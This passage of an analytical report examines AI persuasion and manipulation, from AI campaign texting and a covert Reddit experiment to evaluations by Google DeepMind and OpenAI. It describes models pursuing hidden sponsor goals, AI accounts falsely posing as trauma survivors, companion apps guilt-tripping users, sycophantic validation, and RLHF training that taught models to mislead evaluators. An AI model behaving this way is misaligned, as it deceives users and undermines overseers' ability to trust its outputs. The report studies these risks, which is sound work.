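Published figures for the campaign differ. Wisconsin Public Radio, citing Defend Our Courts, reports more than 1.1 million recipients and over 10,000 people who responded. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports more than a million voters and more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. It gives no source for these numbers, though the Deseret News reporter who wrote it interviewed Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos. Convos's own count is higher, at about 1.17 million voters and 21,000 conversations.

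The traceable numbers come from the group that ran the campaign and the company that sells the software, and both benefit from looking successful. "Over 10,000" and 21,000 don't necessarily contradict each other. The press may have received an earlier count, or one figure may be for people and the other for conversations.

Other campaigns have had similar response rates. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which also sells AI texting, reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. People's Action, a campaign organization, reports that an earlier drive of more than 2.1 million texts and 380,000 attempted phone calls led to over 26,000 conversations. In the last column of the table, each conversation is assumed to move a person by 3 points.

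| Source of the figures | Messages or people | Conversations or replies | Rate | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convos, Wisconsin | 1.17 million people | 21,000 | 1.8% | 0.05 points |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.03 points |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% | 0.02–0.04 points |
| People's Action | 2.5 million texts and calls | 26,000 | 1.0% | 0.03 points |

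The last two rates could understate reach, because one person may receive several texts. Santalucia also says that 5% to 10% of people respond to his company's texts, which is hard to reconcile with a conversation rate of about 1%, though some of those responses may be requests to stop.

In the first row, multiplying 1.8% by an assumed effect of 3 points gives an average of 0.054 points. Lin and colleagues found an effect of roughly 3 points when chatbots argued for Trump or Harris. Even if every conversation moved people by 13 points, as the AI did in the contest with human persuaders, the average would be only 0.23 points.

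Better AI would not necessarily raise the response rate. In Javaid's report, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once someone replies. The AI can then hold thousands of conversations at once without volunteers, but it does not help get people to open the first message. They may be growing less likely to open it. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts and that companies such as Apple now offer filters that move them out of the main inbox.

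Campaigns seem undeterred by these small numbers. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026, halfway to its target for the year. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of users, including a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI".

### What the estimate leaves out

The 3 points come from people who agreed to take part in a study, and the voters who reply to a campaign text may be quite different. They could be supporters who already agree, opponents who want to argue, or undecided people with real questions. The undecided people might move further than paid participants, because they chose the moment and the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently from those who did.

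Counting conversations also leaves out people who read the text but did not reply. A short message might shift their views slightly, and they may far outnumber those who replied.

Texting people repeatedly could start conversations with considerably more of them. If each text had an independent 1.8% chance of starting a conversation, ten texts would start one with about 17% of recipients (1 − 0.982¹⁰). The real figure would be lower, because people who ignore the first text are likely to ignore the next, and some will block the sender. Carroll says recipients can also text the number again at any time during the campaign.

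A small average effect can still matter in a close race. If the 3 points meant that three in every hundred people who talked with the AI changed their vote, 21,000 conversations would change 630 votes. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the presidential election. But a shift on a rating scale may change fewer votes than this, or none. Taylor won her race by a large margin, so the result doesn't show what effect the texts had.

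### The cost of annoying everyone else

A message can also hurt the candidate among people who do not reply. If 1.8% of recipients reply and talking raises the candidate's support among them by 3 points, the overall gain is 0.054 points (0.018 × 3). The text would cancel that gain if it lowered support among everyone else by 0.055 points (0.982 × 0.055 ≈ 0.054). A woman in Ohio told Javaid that she received up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed".

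AI may add to this irritation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The study randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. The table shows how much each change moved ratings on seven-point scales.

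| Rating | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| It would have a positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |
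| Willing to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |

People in both the US and the UK disliked AI outreach, but they were not measurably less willing to take part in it. Persuasive intent also had no measurable effect on willingness in the US. The penalties for AI and for persuasive intent did not reinforce each other, and in the UK they partly overlapped, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to react especially badly to an AI meant to persuade them.

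The participants rated an imagined encounter, and their stated willingness poorly predicts what people do. On average they placed themselves near the middle of the scale, whereas only 1% or 2% of the voters in Wisconsin replied. The experiment also told everyone who was contacting them and why. A campaign that hid its use of AI would avoid the penalty as long as nobody found out.

Some people may even prefer a machine. In the UK, participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk with the AI. Andrew Missey, Convos's other co-founder, told Campaigns & Elections that some voters have longer and more meaningful conversations when they know they are texting an AI. He called this anecdotal, and his company sells the product, but people who dread political arguments may well find software less awkward than a volunteer.

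Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label made no significant difference to how far a message changed people's views. Together, the two studies suggest that voters can think less of an organization for using AI and still accept the AI's argument. The organization's reputation then suffers mainly among people who never had the conversation.

### Field experiments on human campaigning

For decades, political scientists have studied campaigns that voters are free to ignore. In a typical field experiment, they randomly choose which voters a campaign tries to contact, then compare those voters with the ones it left alone. The comparison includes people who hung up, didn't answer the door or threw the leaflet away, so the measured effect depends partly on how many people the campaign reached.

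Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. They found some exceptions. Contact long before election day sometimes had an immediate effect, but it later faded. Campaigns could do better if they found unusually persuadable voters, and persuasion was more feasible in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

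These results are a reason not to assume that laboratory effects carry over to elections. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI moved opinions almost twice as far as professional canvassers did, but doubling the near-zero effect found in elections would still leave it near zero. But the election experiments mostly tested leaflets, calls, advertisements and short visits, and few voters had a long exchange with someone who could answer every question. Wisconsin's judicial race also resembled the exceptions in some respects. The ballot showed no party labels, and an organizer at Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio less than two months before the vote that most residents were still unsure whom to support.

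Real conversations can change the minds of people who have them. In a separate experiment (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), canvassers in Miami talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes, asking them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that such conversations work partly because the other person is accountable for what they say, which an AI is not. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, while every conversation in their own experiments was between strangers.

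A randomized field trial of AI persuasion would settle much of this uncertainty, but none seems to have appeared in 2026. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch wrote in March that most of the research still relied on enforced exposure. The published figures from Wisconsin include no comparison with similar voters who received no texts.

Such a trial is harder than it looks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups in a yes-or-no outcome such as a vote, researchers need up to

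n = 2 × (2.8 × 50 / effect)²

people in each group, with the effect in percentage points. For an effect of 0.054 points, that is more than 13 million people per group, over twice the population of Wisconsin. A campaign could text every voter in the state and still learn nothing reliable about whether the texts worked.

A better design would randomize people after they reply. Half could talk with the AI about the candidate and half about something unrelated, such as where to vote. Broockman and Kalla did something similar in Miami, where the comparison group talked about recycling. If the AI moved people by 3 points, about 4,400 people per group would be enough to detect the effect. Convos had 21,000 conversations, which would have been enough if around 40% of the people had answered a later survey. This design measures the effect on people who chose to talk, and the campaign's own records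 give its reach.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had joined a discussion for their own reasons. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment until it was over.

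*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, reports that they randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The first received only the post. The second also received another language model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's earlier posts. The third had further training on comments that had earned deltas. The first version succeeded with 17% of posts, the second with 18% and the third with 9%, compared with about 3% for human members.

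The accounts posted 1,783 comments in total and received 137 deltas, a rate of only 7.7%. This rate is probably lower because it counts every comment, including follow-ups. An account that answered replies would comment several times in one discussion, but the poster would usually award it one delta at most. The total also includes comments from the less successful third version, and probably comments on posts that were later deleted, which could no longer count as successes.

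The comparison with humans depends on the choice of denominator. A rate of 17% or 18% is about six times the human rate of 3%, while 7.7% is about two and a half times as high. If the human figure counts individual comments, the comparison with 7.7% is fairer.

Neither comparison is randomized. The researchers assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but not to an AI or a human, so the human figure comes from members who chose which posts to answer. Some of those members wrote a quick sentence on a subject they knew little about. Others replied after the poster had stopped reading or had given a delta to somebody else. The AI always wrote a full reply, and the researchers decided where and when to post it. These differences could account for part of the AI's lead even if its arguments were no better. The difference between the versions is more trustworthy and suggests personal information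 added very little, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The forum also made posters unusually likely to engage with opposing arguments, because its rules require them to stay and respond to replies, and its members have said in advance that they are willing to change their minds. An AI that persuades 17% of such people might persuade far fewer in a discussion where nobody has asked for opposing arguments. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and the researchers did not check later whether the new opinion lasted.

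According to the draft, no member voiced concern that an AI might have written the accounts' comments. In the studies of private chats, people who hadn't been warned also rarely brought up AI. But the forum's rules forbid members to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, so their silence is weak evidence that they suspected nothing. Someone with doubts might have reported the account to the moderators, kept quiet or left. The deception did not go entirely unnoticed, because Reddit had removed some of the accounts before the moderators announced the experiment.

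### Whether the deception was justified

The moderators published their objections in April 2025. The forum banned undisclosed AI, and its members had not agreed to take part in research. Some accounts had claimed to be people with painful or sensitive histories, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counselor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Members had replied as though these accounts belonged to real people, sometimes by talking about their own lives. The researchers had also collected personal information about posters and falsely told the language model that those users had given informed consent.

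The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that society needs to know how persuasive AI is in real discussions, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. They said that, to prevent harm, they had read every comment before posting it, and that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project. They also pointed out that people with bad intentions could already do the same without telling anyone.

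The argument about consent is partly right, because members who knew that AI accounts were present would have looked for them, and the researchers would no longer have been studying unwarned people. But researchers can get people's consent to a study without telling them its purpose, as Gressel and colleagues did in the romance-baiting experiment, although volunteers feel obliged to reply, which makes the test less realistic. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using material copied from the same forum, without posting anything there.

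The lack of a human comparison further weakens the defense that the value of the knowledge outweighed the deception, because the experiment could not show whether the AI was more persuasive than people. The researchers could have tested this by having human writers answer a random share of the posts under the same conditions. The experiment also did not require false claims of trauma, since the AI could have argued its points without inventing a biography.

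The university said that its committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It issued a warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to formally publish their results.

### Users who start the conversation themselves

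Everything so far concerns an AI that has to find its audience. Millions of people now start conversations with chatbots themselves, and in those conversations the AI doesn't have to get their attention first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests she knew little about. She photographed her ballot, sent it to Claude and asked whom she should vote for. She probably wouldn't have replied to a campaign's text message, but she wanted an answer from Claude.

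Under these conditions, small effects can add up to more than a texting campaign achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a chatbot's users ask it about an election and its slanted answers move them by 1 point. The average effect across all users would be 0.1 points, about twice the estimate for Wisconsin, although each conversation is only a third as persuasive. The people who ask are also likely to read the answer, because they wanted it.

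Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. They argue that how often people have these conversations may matter more than how persuasive any one of them is, since most of the effect in their experiments had faded after five to ten months. A texting campaign usually gets at most one exchange with each voter. Someone who uses a chatbot daily can have hundreds of conversations in the same period, and later ones can renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

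A campaign cannot simply buy this kind of exposure, however. It would need to influence a popular chatbot's answers, which the chatbot's developer can do much more easily. Developers generally design chatbots to avoid expressing political opinions, and Claude at first declined to tell Taylor how to vote. The daily habit of asking a chatbot therefore creates an opportunity for persuasion, but how much it persuades people depends on the answers.

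A chatbot's answers can also influence votes without anyone intending it. In the article that KSL republished, Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told the Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT which candidate to support as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended one on the false grounds that Trump had endorsed them. A voter who had asked the question would have had less reason to ignore that claim, or to wonder who was behind it, than one who received it in a campaign text.

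## Manipulation by an assistant known to be an AI

Matt Lusty, the consultant who got a false endorsement from ChatGPT, knew he was talking to an AI. Knowing this didn't help him judge the answer, because reliable and unreliable assistants can both truthfully say they are AIs. Suppose one in ten shopping assistants secretly favors a sponsor, and all of them say they are AIs when asked. A user who asks "Are you an AI?" and hears "Yes" still has a one in ten chance of talking to a biased assistant.

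The user knows the assistant is an AI but doesn't know its aim, or that its answer is wrong. A company can set an aim in the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the conversation and users normally can't see. When an AI openly argues for a policy, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues tested against human experts, users can at least tell which position it is promoting. But when an assistant recommends a vacuum cleaner, the advice may look the same whether or not somebody paid for it.

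### Hidden aims in advice and shopping

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, told 233 participants that the study was about personalized AI help with decisions. Some participants read an imaginary person's request, such as for a fitness tracker within a budget, and rated four options. One option suited the request, and the others were harmful, such as a tracker that might not exist or a cheap one with a costly subscription. Other participants considered emotional problems, such as criticism at work, where the harmful options included self-blame. Everyone then talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

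One version of the assistant had instructions to serve the user. A second, manipulative version had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which would make the difference 26.5 percentage points instead of 33.1.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of tactics did not make the assistant more effective at causing harmful switches.

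Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether participants had noticed a hidden motive, but some mentioned one in their written comments. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those who used the simpler manipulative assistant did so, as did 28.9% of those who used the version with the list of tactics and none of those who used the neutral assistant. In the emotional scenarios, all three rates were below 10% and did not differ significantly. More people may have had doubts without writing them down, but large majorities found the manipulative assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those who used the simpler one for financial decisions.

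These participants were choosing for an imaginary person, so the choice did not affect them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American eBook readers chose a book they expected to receive. They had consented to research that might involve deception, but most did not know that the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored.

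| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | About 12% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | About 10% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | At least 35% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

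The approximate figures and the minimum in the last column are calculated from the paper's combined score for noticing bias and naming the right books.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points. On balance, it changed the choice of nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book (34.4 of 73.2 points). Few people reported bias, but those who did usually knew which books the chatbot had favored. With the neutral chatbot as the comparison, participants' answers correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot and about 0.25 for the one that hid its intent. The lower figure is close to the average that Bond and DePaulo found for detecting human lies. Hiding its intent also reduced the chatbot's effect on choices by more than half.

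The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points, or roughly a third of the persuasive effect. The warned and unwarned groups also took part a few weeks apart, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

Labels may have helped so little because they identify the sponsored book without showing that the chatbot has undersold the others. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about other books, and they often described the alternatives flatly or added discouraging caveats. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, although the researchers did not vary these techniques separately.

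The experiment is better evidence of influence than of harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. But many readers would probably be content with any of several books, whereas a poor choice of medicine or pension could do lasting damage.

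### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The results also contributed to Google DeepMind's safety reporting on the model. Participants in the finance and health experiments thought they were trying out a new AI platform. Those in the public policy experiments believed local civic groups were involved, but the groups did not exist.

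Gemini secretly argued for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In one condition, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent information. A comparison group read cards that also favored one side. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many people who initially leaned the other way changed sides.

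| Subject | Read cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the AI also affected what people did with real money. About 62% of those who talked with the manipulative version risked part of a bonus on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In public policy, the AI's effect on donations was too small to distinguish from chance.

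In the policy and finance conversations, as in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the hidden goal mattered much more than the instruction to manipulate. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions changed about the same number of minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Counting only manipulative phrases would therefore give a poor estimate of how much the model influences people.

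Akbulut and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed manipulation. The nearest measure is how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the chatbot was "balanced and objective". The manipulative version scored about 3.5 in both finance and policy, above the midpoint, although it had argued for one side throughout. In health, where Gemini had less influence, it scored 2.6. Participants also found it repetitive and less helpful there, so the lower score may reflect greater suspicion or just a worse impression of the chatbot.

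### What users and trained reviewers recognize

People recognize more manipulation when they are asked about it and can compare a reply with an honest alternative. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users in their late teens and twenties. The study's advertisement did not mention manipulation. For each of 11 situations, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral one, then said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. They recognized the manipulation in 82.9% of cases by one count in the paper, and in about 7.5 of the 11 situations (68%) by another.

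Recognition depended on the kind of manipulation. About 91% of participants objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedtime lighting by recommending particular lamps with prices. Only half objected to excessive flattery, and 56% to needlessly long answers. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot promoted books, only 22.3% of shoppers reported bias, but they had asked for recommendations and had no neutral reply to compare. The recognition rates in the interviews also don't account for false alarms.

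Some participants doubted themselves instead of the chatbot. One said an unexpected personal question had crossed a line and made him uncomfortable, but he did not call it manipulative. Others assumed that chatbots normally behaved this way. In the flattery example, a chatbot guessed that the user's IQ was in the top 1% or 2%. One participant, who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would assume the AI was right if it said this about her, even without specific evidence.

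Seeing a neutral reply could change how a participant judged a chatbot's answer. One participant found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised a user for giving up their medication. After reading the more careful answer beside it, she asked, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" People using a chatbot at home usually see only one answer, so they can't make this comparison.

When participants recognized the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative version 18% of the time. One participant wanted the chatbot's exact, flattering guess at an IQ score, despite not fully believing it.

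Trained reviewers do not provide a clear standard for judging these replies. Akbulut and colleagues had laypeople and university experts in persuasion and manipulation label some of the replies, and also tested a language model as an automated reviewer. The model matched the experts on 95% of clear examples. It matched human raters on only 57% of a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the automated reviewer had flagged.

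Experts and laypeople agreed slightly less than chance would predict on a small sample of the harder replies, scoring −0.05 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between experts and the automated reviewer was also poor, at 0.15. Reviewers with written definitions may flag praise or social pressure that users consider normal. Shi and colleagues' participants were quicker to object when a chatbot advertised something, invaded their privacy or got in the way of their task.

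### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Users of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, also know they are talking to an AI. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. In 37% of cases, the app used an emotional tactic to keep the conversation going, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or promising a secret or a selfie.

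The replies came from real apps, but GPT-4o played the users, with four exchanges before each goodbye. To find out whether people say goodbye to chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues examined three other sets of conversations and found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations. If those rates also applied to the six apps, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The share could be higher for devoted users, who say goodbye more often because their conversations are longer.

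De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as ordinary ones. The multiple is so large partly because people have little reason to keep writing after an ordinary goodbye. Those who stayed after a manipulative reply did so out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

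In the last experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A person can therefore notice the manipulation and still stay longer, even if only to argue, and a company that measured success by time spent in the app would count the extra time in its favor.

### What conversation logs can show

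*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The researchers used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to look for conversations that could disempower people. They defined these as conversations that could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, Claude's developer.

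In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. None of this required a sponsor or secret instruction. A user looking for a hidden aim might find none, because Claude was often agreeing with them or doing what they had asked.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs about reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in discussions of relationships, lifestyle and health.

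Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. They became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings.

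Logs can reveal problems too rare for an ordinary experiment to find, and they record what people ask for when no researcher has given them a task. But they have no comparison group, so they can't show what a user would have believed or done without Claude. They also rarely show what happened next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found evidence of actual harm in a few cases. For example, some users, including one who wrote "it wasn't me," came back to say that they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

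Classification errors also matter more when rates are this low. If an automated reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 1,500 false alarms in a sample of this size, as many as the upper limit for the most common severe problem. The reviewer could also miss harm that builds up over months, because each conversation may look harmless by itself.

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply at the time, and someone who later regrets following the advice may never return to change the rating. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a conversation did no harm, but it doesn't prove that the user was misled. Some users may have wanted Claude to make a decision for them and still be satisfied with that decision a year later.

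### When approval shapes the model

Users' approval also matters because developers use human ratings to train models. Wen and colleagues showed a danger of this in their 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the models more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 for programming problems.

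These evaluators resembled adversarial judges because their job was to find mistakes, but they had too little time to check everything. Nobody had told the models to mislead the evaluators, but the training rewarded answers that looked right, which on hard problems can be easier to produce than correct ones.

Later work found related problems. Shi and colleagues describe research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to flatter users and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer and can be used to score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential to disempower the user.

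Developers now also train models on written principles and AI-generated examples, though Sharma and colleagues say human feedback remains central. The preference model did not consistently favor disempowering replies, so training on approval may explain only some of the problems in Claude's conversations.

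## Which judge evaluations and laws assume

Developers rely on human judgment again when they test whether a finished model can manipulate people. Few of them describe the person they have in mind, so their choice of participants, or of a substitute for them, usually determines what kind of person the test assumes.

### What developers and institutes test

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would reach the "critical" level for persuasion if it could persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own interests, a threshold quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Since "almost anyone" includes people who are alert and skilled, OpenAI was close to assuming the strongest judge.

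In some of OpenAI's persuasion tests, the target was another model. The system card for GPT-4.5, from February 2025, describes a test in which the model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone with $100. GPT-4.5 often got money by asking for only two or three dollars. In another test, it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. Such tests are cheap to repeat, but a person might not give in to the same requests as GPT-4o.

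OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework two months later. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the framework prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. The company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for research.

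The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its section on manipulation focuses on AI that could influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, especially over several exchanges and when people are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it. That includes both millions of casual users and a few people, such as ministers, who have advisers. Developers who sign the code must write risk scenarios and run up-to-date evaluations, but they choose the participants themselves.

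OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code, includes manipulation again. It defines three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release addresses risks such as influence operations better than testing them beforehand.

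That argument has some merit, because a campaign's effect depends heavily on reach, which a test before release can't measure. But monitoring mostly shows what a campaign's operator is doing. OpenAI might see that an account has written a thousand romantic messages without learning whether anyone believed them. It also can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

Google introduced a warning level for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The definition specifies the context but not what kind of person the model must be able to influence.

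Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 paid adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to change their minds and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared changes in the two groups' opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the warning level, but outsiders can't check this because the company did not say how large an effect would have triggered an alert.

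Google also had a chatbot play the user and counted how often Gemini tried to manipulate it. Gemini 3 Pro tried more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was no better at influencing people. A chatbot works well here because the test measures what Gemini writes and does not depend on a realistic reaction.

Tests of a model's willingness to manipulate can still give conflicting results. Google reports that outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and rarely got an overtly harmful response. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's testers may have used different prompts, and a calm, well-written argument for something terrible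 may not count as "overtly harmful".

Google continued this work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which devotes about 15 pages to manipulation and includes independent testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks among the capabilities the company assesses.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, has set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion. In 2024 the company measured how much written arguments by Claude and by people changed the opinions of adults who were paid to take part. Sharma and colleagues came closer to casual use by analyzing ordinary users' conversations with Claude, but they could not measure how much Claude had influenced those users.

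Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which paid adults with no particular reason for suspicion discussed politics with an AI. The institute has also studied people who are already suspicious enough to ask whether they are talking to an AI, in *RealityTest*.

| Tester | What the AI tries to do, or what testers count | Target |
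|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until 2025 | Obtain money or a secret word | Another model |
| Google | Change opinions, donations and signatures | Paid adults |
| Google | Attempts at manipulation | A chatbot playing a user |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Change opinions with written arguments | Paid adults |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 experiments | Change political opinions | Paid adults |
| UK AI Security Institute, *RealityTest* | Admissions of being an AI | Questions that people wrote for an imagined chat |

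Experts take part in this research as reviewers or as rival persuaders, but none of the tests in the table has an AI try to persuade an expert.

### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Using a chatbot to play the user is more of a problem when researchers want to know whether manipulation works. Evidence from 2026 suggests that such a chatbot can give realistic answers but still poorly predict how much a message will change people.

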